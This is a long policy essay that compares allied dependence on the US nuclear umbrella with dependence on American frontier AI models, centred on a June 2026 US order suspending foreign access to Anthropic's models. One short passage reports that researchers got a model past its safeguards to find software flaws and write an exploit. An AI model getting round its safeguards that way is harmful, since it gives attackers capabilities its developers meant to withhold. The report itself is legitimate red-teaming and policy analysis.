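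Elections are a problem for any protector, and France elects a new president in spring 2027. Macron cannot run again, and in October 2026 Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally was leading in the polls. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz describe her party as hostile to European nuclear commitments, while the Journal reports that it has implicitly endorsed forward deterrence. Both may be right, since the party could accept a scheme that commits France to very little. According to the Journal, Macron kept full French control partly so that politicians across the spectrum could support the scheme. That control may help the scheme survive the election, but it also makes the scheme less valuable to allies.

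A president whom allies did not trust would do damage even without ending the scheme. Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear specialist, expects a National Rally presidency to weaken both deterrence of Russia and reassurance of allies, and Le Pen has had warm relations with Putin in the past. Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz want Macron to entrench the scheme through regular ministerial meetings, joint exercises and treaty commitments. These would make it harder to abandon, but no treaty can make a future president willing to use the weapons.

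Britain has a different weakness, its reliance on American missiles. It can fire them on its own, so it offers some insurance against an American president who hesitates in a crisis, but much less against a lasting break with Washington. France builds its own missiles, so it offers better insurance against such a break.

### Three governments to worry about

The best argument for a second protector holds even if that protector is no more reliable than the first. Rzeczpospolita explains that Russia cannot count on political paralysis in one capital to disable all Western deterrence if two others can also decide to retaliate. NATO has long used this argument. ECFR's *The bear with the bomb* notes that the allies recognised the separate deterrent role of the British and French forces in their 1974 Ottawa Declaration.

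The invented attacker from earlier, who is deterred by a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, might put the chance at only 2 per cent for each of Washington, Paris and London. If the three decide independently, the chance that at least one retaliates is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent, which is enough to deter the attacker. But if the attacker thinks Paris and London would act only if Washington did, the chance is still 2 per cent. The threshold would also rise from 5 to about 9 per cent if the attacker expected a smaller French or British strike, with a loss of 100 instead of 190.

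France's decision to use nuclear weapons would be only partly independent of America's. France designed its forces to act without the United States, but a French president would surely be more cautious if the Americans had just refused to fight. Having more decision-makers also does more to worry Russia than to reassure Estonia, which would need much better odds than 6 per cent. Narang told the Journal that the French scheme was probably better than nothing but no substitute for the American umbrella.

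### Daalder's new bargain

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 that Europe should combine the protectors it has. He considers three other responses and finds each inadequate. Keeping the American umbrella while Europeans take over conventional defence would not restore trust, even with more American weapons in more countries. National bombs, which Tusk has publicly raised as an idea and which have supporters in Germany and Sweden, would take years to build and could set off an arms race. The French scheme helps, but it offers neither joint control nor an unconditional guarantee.

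His alternative has three parts. First, the United States would replace its B61 bombs in Europe with missiles that aircraft could launch from a safe distance, and Europeans would pay for a new long-range nuclear missile that France and Britain would develop together. Aircraft from non-nuclear allies could carry it. Second, France would join the Nuclear Planning Group without putting its forces under NATO command, and the group's European members would meet regularly without the Americans. Third, the allies would have more influence over the strategy for using nuclear weapons, although the American, British and French leaders would still decide whether to use them. In return, the non-nuclear allies would help pay and would reaffirm their promise not to build nuclear weapons.

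This is close to the settlement of the 1960s, in which West Germany got a seat in the planning group and renounced nuclear weapons, but with three protectors instead of one. France would have to concede the most. Macron has ruled out sharing the planning or execution of a strike, and putting a French-built missile under a German or Polish jet would breach that rule. It would also bring back the NPT objection that the present French scheme avoids. Regular meetings among Europeans would be much easier to arrange, and the ten partners would no longer have to rely on telephone calls.

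Daalder's objection to the first option applies in part to his own plan. If new American weapons cannot persuade Europeans that a president would use them, neither can new missiles and a larger role in planning. His bargain could still add a French president and a British prime minister who had prepared with the allies for the possibility that the American president would refuse to use American weapons.

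## June 2026: Washington cuts allies off from frontier AI models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models. Europeans who doubt the American nuclear umbrella can at least look to French and British weapons, but they had no comparable fallback in AI. Europe's one serious contender in frontier AI was the French company Mistral, whose models lagged behind the American ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The order lasted 18 days, and allied governments spent much of that time asking Washington to restore their access.

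### Why access to Mythos mattered

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, because of the model's hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. No earlier model had completed the attack. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

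Defenders had limited time to use the same skill. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse. It also reported that organisations could now find flaws faster than they could check and repair them. An organisation that got the model in April could therefore start its repairs about two months before one that got it in June.

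### Who got in first

Britain was the first foreign country to get access, through AISI. By April its officials were also negotiating supervised use for British companies, especially in finance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026).

Other allies had much less access. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cyber agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, The Decoder reported. Even the BSI could not test the model. On 21 April Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, argued that competition would suffer unless all relevant institutions had access, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Three weeks later the EU was still waiting for access, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic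 shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

The programme expanded to about 150 more organisations on 2 June. TechCrunch names 14 of the countries involved, 11 of which are NATO members or American treaty allies in Asia and the Pacific. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the EU also reached an agreement with Anthropic that month to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the next version, Mythos 5. Some of the new organisations had probably not yet used the programme's model when the order came on 12 June, because they had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

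SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, was among the 150 but lost its access before Washington issued any order. According to Tom's Hardware, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the company's access because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but other companies in its parent group have extensive Chinese interests, including in semiconductors. Washington had not yet threatened export controls, so a request was enough to cut off a company in an allied country.

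### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

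Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Two accounts of what set off the order have come out since:

- **A way around the safeguards.** Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Amazon's chief executive passed this on to officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.
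- **The list of partners.** The government had approved 111 organisations for access. Anthropic then told it of about 50 more, including a South Korean carrier, and took several days to name them. This is the Washington Post's account, as relayed in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

Both may be true, since either would have worried officials who wanted to keep the technology from China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model", not a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

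Anthropic disputes that the Amazon finding justified such a drastic response. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the technique gave Chinese military intelligence nothing it could not already get from a Chinese model.

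The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it, but people who use Fable 5 receive answers and never see the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this an export is a considerable stretch, because the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on millions of answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the order's legal and factual basis, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), and five days later an American company sued.

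### Why allies were included

The evidence suggests that Washington did not intend to punish its allies. Lutnick said he was concerned about adversaries, and the regulation he cited covers military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. While the order was in force, a White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*.

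The administration's quarrel with Anthropic may have contributed to the cutoff. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national security blacklist. But officials soon also restricted an OpenAI model, so the quarrel cannot be the whole explanation.

Washington could still have exempted its allies. A 2025 Biden administration rule on AI exports had given 18 close allies and partners easier terms, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it. Lutnick's order made no exceptions, and he did not have to consult the officials who deal with allies. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that a letter of this kind does not need their formal approval and that no interdepartmental review had taken place.

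When de Gaulle doubted the American nuclear guarantee, he assumed that a president would at least weigh the ally's interests against his own country's. There is little sign that anyone in June 2026 did so before the letter went out. Allies may find it harder to guard against being overlooked, because they cannot argue their case when nobody thinks the decision is about them. In the Washington Declaration, the United States promised to try to consult South Korea on nuclear use, but no ally is known to have had a similar promise about AI.

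### Americans first

Washington lifted the restrictions in stages:

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| After 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| From 26 June | Nobody | Organisations on an approved list |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with partners abroad still waiting |

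Every organisation on the list of 26 June was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick let those organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5, so a German engineer at an approved American company could use it before the German government could. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

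On 30 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic reopened Fable 5 the next day but was still coordinating with the government over Mythos 5 for its partners abroad, so Washington still had some influence over the stronger version after lifting the legal restriction.

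Anthropic did a lot for the US government during those weeks. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. It promised American officials early access to its most capable new models, computing power for their tests, and staff to work alongside them, but offered allied governments nothing comparable. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

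### OpenAI's staged release

In late June, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request. According to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, Politico reported that these partners were approved American firms. OpenAI complained that such government reviews were not sustainable.

An ally would find a request like this harder to challenge than the order to Anthropic. The order cited a statute and a regulation that Congress and the courts could examine, but they have little to review if a company simply agrees to what officials ask.

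An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June makes such requests routine. Under its voluntary arrangement, developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the government would see the model before any of those partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not use this arrangement. An American company that wants to give a German agency early access to a model therefore has good reason to ask Washington first.

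### "Trusted partners" at the G7

G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both Anthropic models were off. They discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Diplomats had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. The National (2026) reported that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told the leaders and the heads of the AI companies that sharing was in everybody's interest because European and American financial systems are connected. Macron said he had pressed Trump on the subject.

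The leaders did not adopt the scheme. In a joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Nine days later, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" for a list that included no foreign organisations.

NATO was no more help. Before its summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, an official told Politico to expect only brief mentions of AI and cyber security in the closing statement. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, NATO's former cyber policy chief, said allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and she expected them to talk on the sidelines. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, planned to send nobody. Jeanne Shaheen, a US senator, said she would go partly to reassure allies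 that the United States would not "alienate them" over AI models. NATO has a Nuclear Planning Group but no equivalent for AI.

### What has been settled since

No government appears to have announced a working trusted-partner scheme. Later in the summer, the German Marshall Fund found that the allies still had no shared framework for controlling such technology, and proposed a transatlantic working group. The EU and the United States have committed to pursuing an agreement on recognising each other's cybersecurity rules. Such a group might one day operate under that agreement, but the agreement would not by itself entitle anyone to use a model.

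Allies have instead got access one model at a time. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, about three months after its agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it. If an attacker got hold of the newer model, the situation would be close to The Economist's example of an attacker with version 5 and a defender with version 4.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI before release, although it did give it to comparable American organisations. The newspaper called this a first for a major model. Anthropic has not publicly explained why. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American AI companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think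 tank, called any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

OpenAI later let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. Later that month the White House requested an end to AISI's access to new models, but it reversed the request in October. Even when AISI has access, its tests only help British officials judge how dangerous a model is. A British hospital that wants to find the security holes in its own software needs to use the model itself.

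### What allied governments said and did

Allied politicians reacted angrily. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the order showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security. In France, politicians from the far left to the conservative right, including several candidates in the 2027 presidential election, also raised the issue.

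On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that France would adopt an AI model based on Mistral's technology, and that its domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American company Palantir (Kim 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*). Germany's domestic intelligence agency has also dropped Palantir. These are real purchasing decisions, but they have little to do with Mythos. Palantir sells data analysis software, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to have picked a new supplier in the four days after Lutnick's letter.

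The EU's largest commitment came before the order. On 3 June the European Commission proposed a package on technological sovereignty, including a law meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It aims for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. On 7 July it added an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which warns of frontier systems that others can "suddenly switch off" (quoted in Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). The plan calls for Europe to build its own frontier models and to get access to others' models in a more structured way. It is not a law, and no new law or budget that began as a response to the June order has come to light.

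The order did not drive allies out of American technology projects either. Britain, Japan and South Korea were already members of Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure the supply of computer chips and other parts of the AI industry against China. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school warned that the cut-off could encourage allies to rely less on American AI over the longer term. But Japan and Australia, which had complained about losing the models, signed the November declaration on AI supply chains.

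### Access failed, and nobody tested protection

The AI umbrella failed in June when allies lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The direct damage was probably small, because the two models had been out for only three days and Lutnick's order did not name Mythos Preview, which the first partners had used since April. But allies lost confidence that a model they build into their defences will still be available the next day. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europeans had always known about this dependence but "never really felt" it.

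No ally is known to have come under a serious cyberattack in those 18 days and asked the United States to use Mythos on its behalf, so the cutoff didn't test whether Washington would use the model to protect allies. Washington had never promised to do so, though it may have the means, since Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency, America's electronic spying service, use Mythos against adversaries' networks. An ally that Washington forgot about in June could reasonably wonder whether it would get help during an attack, but it would be guessing, because different officials would make that decision with much more at stake.

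Nuclear history gives some reason to distinguish an ally's protection from access to its technology. The United States committed itself to Britain's defence in 1949, while the McMahon Act still shut Britain out of American atomic secrets.

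## Which forms of nuclear assurance could work for AI

Over seventy years, the United States and its allies found several ways to make the US promise of nuclear protection more believable, including treaties, bombs on allied soil, coded locks and planning groups. Each has a possible counterpart in AI. The AI proposals below are real, but most of the comparisons are inferences, because few of the people who propose AI deals have the nuclear versions in mind.

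Two differences between nuclear weapons and AI affect nearly all of these forms of assurance. The American government owns its nuclear weapons, but private companies own the frontier models, so an ally needs approval from both the company and Washington. A company that serves a model over the internet can also cut off a customer within hours from another continent, whereas Washington would at least have to send aircraft to remove its bombs from Germany.

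A nuclear promise also keeps some of its value when people doubt it. The hypothetical attacker described earlier did not attack if it saw a 5 per cent chance of retaliation. But a hospital cannot plan around a model it has only a 5 per cent chance of being able to use next week.

### A guarantee of equal access

The AI counterpart of a defence treaty would be a legal promise that allied customers can buy a frontier model on the same day and on the same terms as American customers. Forethought, a research organisation, wants "middle powers" to insist on this and on comparable access for their armed forces. It uses the term for countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, which are rich and capable but cannot match the United States or China in AI.

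A guarantee that would have covered the events of June might work like this:

1. Congress exempts named allies from licence requirements for frontier models, so that an official cannot impose one by letter.
2. The developers sign contracts with allied governments that also cover private firms in those countries.
3. If Washington restricts a model because it is dangerous, the restriction applies to Americans too, or lapses after a fixed number of days unless Washington has given the ally its reasons.

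Leicht argues that a firm buying AI access online usually cannot enforce the terms, because young companies still change their prices and products constantly. He wants governments to negotiate framework agreements with the developers instead. He considers the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which stalled, the closest attempt so far.

For two weeks in June, a guarantee of equal access would not have helped German customers, because American customers had no access either. It would have started to matter on 26 June, when Washington let only American organisations back in.

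Equal access also contradicts the policy American officials have described. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the September request to keep new models from Britain's AISI because it wanted the US government to test them first. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico, a senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

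A treaty that stops Washington from forbidding a sale still cannot make a company sell. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose their own early partners, Anthropic through Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a transfer of power from the companies to the government. Whichever account is right, an ally needs promises from both the government and the company.

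Leicht identifies three risks for a country that imports AI. The seller can overcharge it, give computing power to others during a shortage, or cut it off. A contract can protect against overcharging, especially if the buyer can switch to a competitor. It protects less well against scarcity, because the seller can always claim a shortage that the contract does not cover. Leicht thinks no country can fully protect itself against a cut-off.

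A guarantee would still be worth having, because the most likely explanation for what happened in June is that nobody in Washington thought about the allies. An official who had to check a list of exempt countries before sending a letter would at least be reminded of them. The exemption should be in a statute, though, because a new administration can rescind a regulation, as Trump's did with the Biden rule.

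### Weights and computing power on allied soil

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The AI equivalent of a hosted bomb could be a set of weights or just the machines that run them. The difference matters a great deal to the host, which needs the weights to run the model independently.

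| What the ally hosts | Who holds the keys | What the ally has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre that an American company operates | The company | Buildings and chips that it may be unable to use |
| Weights at a site that both countries guard | Both governments | The current model, if the locks let it keep running |
| Its own copy of the weights | The ally | The current model, without updates |

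Most current deals fall in the top row. Forethought recommends offering companies secure sites for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their best models. It thinks the companies would gain too, because operations abroad would strengthen them in disputes with their own government. That may be true, but a data centre outside Frankfurt that is run from California gives Germany no more control over the model than a subscription does.

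Leicht's suggestion is closer to NATO's arrangement. He wants governments to run their most sensitive applications in high-security domestic data centres, under contracts written for the purpose. A B61 bomb stays locked unless an American supplies the code, and the host countries accept this because they hope never to use it. But an ally that uses a model to check its power grid every day would need the opposite default, with the model running unless both governments agree to stop it.

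A model that nobody can switch off still becomes outdated. A copy of Mythos 5 handed over in June would have been a version behind within three months. Leicht's claim that a country cannot stockpile AI capability is right about computing power rented by the hour, but a copy of the weights, with the chips to run it, comes close to a stockpile. Although it would lose value every month, it would still be far better than what most allies had on 13 June.

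The stronger objection would come from Washington. Unlike a stolen bomb, stolen weights can be copied without limit, and their owner may never learn of the theft. Officials who feared in June that Chinese or Russian intelligence might merely use Anthropic's models are unlikely to want copies of the weights in a dozen allied capitals. The companies would object too, since the weights are most of what they have to sell. If hosting happens at all, it will probably start at a few sites with Americans present, in countries whose security services Washington already trusts.

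### Locks that both sides hold

American bombs in Europe have coded locks, so the United States does not have to rely only on guards. Something similar for AI chips exists as a proposal. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips that carry a small extra component, the guarantee processor, which can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing or refuse to do something that the rules forbid. They wrote mainly about agreements between governments that distrust each other. Applied to a model hosted by an ally, their idea might work as follows:

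1. The two governments agree on rules. The ally may use the model to defend its own networks, for example, but may not copy the weights out or retrain it.
2. Both governments sign the rules with a cryptographic key, and engineers load them onto the chips.
3. The guarantee processor checks each job against the rules before the chip runs it.
4. Any change to the rules, including an order to switch the model off, needs both signatures.

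The ally would have to trust that the chip contains no hidden switch. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two US encryption standards. For cases of deep distrust, they propose building the processor twice, with each side designing and manufacturing one. Every job passes through both, and the device locks itself if the results differ. The part that compares the results sits inside several nested protective cases made by different sides. Aarne and Petrie hope this would raise the cost of security only from something like 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

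Two rivals can accept that design, because for them a chip that stops is the safe outcome. But an ally could again be cut off, this time by hardware instead of by letter, because either side could halt the machine by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie see a related danger in letting one bloc build the other's processor, since the builder could use a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other side's chips. An ally would do better to require two signatures for changes to the rules but not for ordinary use, with a basic set of permissions that stays in force whenever the governments disagree. Aarne and Petrie include such a fallback in their plans for larger agreements.

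Theft is harder to design away. One of their safeguards is to take a random sample of finished devices, say one in a thousand, and examine each for tampering. If n devices are compromised and inspectors sample a share p, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If inspectors have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching any single compromised device (p = 0.001), they have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one in a batch of 1,000 and about a 10 per cent chance in a batch of 100. Aarne and Petrie point out that someone who wants to extract a powerful model may need to compromise only one device. Sampling therefore guards well against large-scale cheating but hardly at all against a spy who wants the model's weights. Aarne and Petrie would add safeguards such as independent tests of every guarantee processor and tamper-evident packaging during shipping.

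The locks that AI chips would need are not ready. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial security features are often too weak, partly because chip companies rush to sell the next product. A lock on a nuclear bomb mainly has to delay unauthorized use until American forces can recover the bomb, while a lock on a chip would have to withstand a government with good laboratories and years to work on it.

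### A forum that hears before the order goes out

AI has nothing comparable to South Korea's Nuclear Consultative Group, and the dispute over British testing of AI models shows how allies manage without one. The White House made its request to the companies, and Britain then lobbied to reverse it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a recent summit with King Charles III brought ministers and technology executives together and secured the reversal.

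Most allies have no king who could help with this, and even Britain does not regard the result as settled. Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's early access still depends on voluntary agreements with the developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

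A consultation body would cost little to set up. The American members would need to include the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and the National Cyber Director's office, because those two made the decisions in June and September. The State Department could not represent the American side alone, since a Commerce letter does not need its approval. The allied members would need to include the cyber agencies that use the models. The developers would also have to attend, because they can withhold a model without a government order. Before restricting a model, Washington would tell the members what it had found and how long it expected the restriction to last, and the members would tell Washington which hospitals, banks or power companies were using the model.

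Consulting allies ought to be easier for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a president who has to answer a missile attack might have only minutes. In June, several days passed between the release of Fable 5 and Lutnick's letter, and Commerce could have called the German and Japanese governments in an afternoon.

Officials would have one good reason to refuse. If they think hostile users are exploiting a model, a warning sent to 30 governments may also reach those users, who could hurry to get what they want before access ends. Washington could reduce this risk by warning only a few officials in each country, a day or so ahead, or by letting certain public bodies keep access for the first two weeks. The United States would surely insist on the Washington Declaration's escape clause and promise only to "make every effort". An ally would still be better off than in June, because officials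 are less likely to forget allies when a body has the job of asking about them. That body would not help if a president had considered the allies and still wanted to cut them off.

### Mutual dependence

The United States built bases and stationed troops in allied countries partly to show that it had something to lose there. The AI counterpart would be mutual dependence, where the country leading in AI would hurt itself by cutting off its ally. Several proposals claim to create this, but most would leave the ally more dependent than the leader.

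Under an executive order of July 2025, the American government has its own programme to promote exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and applications. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* describes the aim as making the United States the global supplier of AI. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, the programme includes financing through the World Bank and two US agencies, a technology corps within the Peace Corps, and an initiative to combine partner countries' leading AI companies with American technology.

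Its supporters openly want to lock customers in. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which Leicht co-wrote, recommends that Washington concentrate on treaty allies and important undecided countries, and establish American technology there before China offers a credible alternative. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, notes that a German or Japanese company can join an American-led bid, and that a country's choice of supplier becomes "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place. The op-ed presents this as a reason for America to move quickly, but it could equally be a reason for customers to examine the contract carefully.

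*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in a public-private partnership with heavily secured facilities. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, expand if that went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Countries would join to get access to advanced chips. If the partners jointly owned the result, it would be the AI counterpart of the Multilateral Force, a fleet that the United States and its allies never built. The AI version has one clear advantage, since the partners could use a shared model every day, while the United States could have vetoed any use of the fleet's missiles.

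Belfield expected training runs to become so expensive that almost no company could afford them. He estimated that a run in 2030 might use five gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. But the companies have kept going on their own, and Leicht writes that gigawatts of new American capacity are due to come online within a year. So Washington and the companies need allied money less than Belfield thought, and the companies have little reason to merge their projects into a joint one.

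The sharpest dispute is about whether Europe's factories would give it leverage. In *Alliance Engine*, Leicht argued that American companies should supply the models and Europe the industrial data and know-how. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the economist Caffarra (2026) quotes his claim that allies with manufacturing capacity could capture some of the growth from AI and "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return". By her account, he argues that neither side could exploit the other once factory and model were integrated, because each would need the other.

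Caffarra answers that the factory would need the model far more than the model's owner would need the factory. A month later she set out the economics in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026). The side with more bargaining power gets the profits, bargaining power depends on having alternatives, and a manufacturer that has rebuilt its processes around one model no longer has any. She adds that long-term contracts will not protect the manufacturer, because circumstances change and courts can rarely enforce such terms. She cites app stores as a precedent, where European firms expected fair treatment because a store needs apps, but there were two stores and two million apps.

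Suppose a machine maker and an AI company can earn 100 a year together. A common assumption in bargaining theory is that each gets what it could earn without the other, plus half of what they gain by cooperating.

| Situation | Machine maker without the deal | AI company without the deal | Machine maker gets | AI company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before integration | 40 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Only the machine maker depends on the deal | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
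| Both depend on it | 10 | 0 | 55 | 45 |

Caffarra expects the middle row, in which the machine maker ends up with the 40 it could have earned without any deal. Leicht expects the bottom row. Leicht's earlier work gives Caffarra some support, because he stresses there that computing power is easy to redirect. An AI company that loses a German customer can sell the same capacity to somebody else the next day.

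Caffarra's case also has a gap, because she says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have nearly caught up with the best American ones. If they have, a careful manufacturer could keep one in reserve and stay close to the top row. Leicht recommends roughly this in *Import Imperatives*, where he wants importers to own the software that connects a model to their systems so they can switch models. The two mostly agree that the danger is being tied to one supplier. Caffarra doubts that a firm can avoid this once a model has absorbed its designs, prices and correspondence. The evidence from app stores suggests she is more likely to be right about firms that don't plan for it from the start.

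Neither of them does much to address the failure that allies actually suffered. In June Anthropic closed the models because the US government had ordered it to, even though it lost its foreign customers by doing so. Making a company dependent on Europe is useful because it gives the company a reason to lobby Washington, but it does not bind Washington. ECFR's *Capability club* notes that the United States has already used its technological strength to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, one of its closest partners.

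To restrain the government, allies would have to hold something it needs, and chips are the obvious candidate. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide, while each item on the list of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, summarises a proposal that Judith Dada published in The Economist after the June cut-off, in which allies would bargain together for access. The Netherlands makes the essential chip-making machines, South Korea makes advanced memory, Japan makes other equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. guywj acknowledges that Washington could break up the group by offering each country a separate deal. France's partners already have a mild version of this problem, with ten separate steering groups.

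Forethought proposes that allies trade chips for access to American AI, with a credible plan to sell to China instead if Washington refuses. It also suggests that allies might one day demand "kill switches" on American data centres, so that they could destroy the machines if the United States withdrew access. This is the closest anyone has come to applying nuclear deterrence between allies, and it has the usual problem of credibility, because a Dutch government that wrecked data centres in Virginia would be starting a conflict with its own nuclear protector. A threat to stop servicing chip-making machines would be smaller and easier to believe.

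### A promise not to use AI against allies

US allies have worried about whether the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend them, and hardly ever about whether it would use those weapons against them. AI makes the second worry harder to dismiss, because a government with a large lead in AI could break into an ally's networks, sway its elections or dictate terms of trade without firing a weapon. A Danish official could reasonably worry about this in a year when Washington has announced that it intends to acquire Greenland.

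Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They focus on adversaries, chiefly the risk that China or Russia might start a war to stop the United States from getting too far ahead, so applying their work to allies is an inference. They see two obstacles to such a promise. The United States may later be so powerful that today's penalties for breaking the promise look trivial, and the people who made it may leave office or come to enjoy the power.

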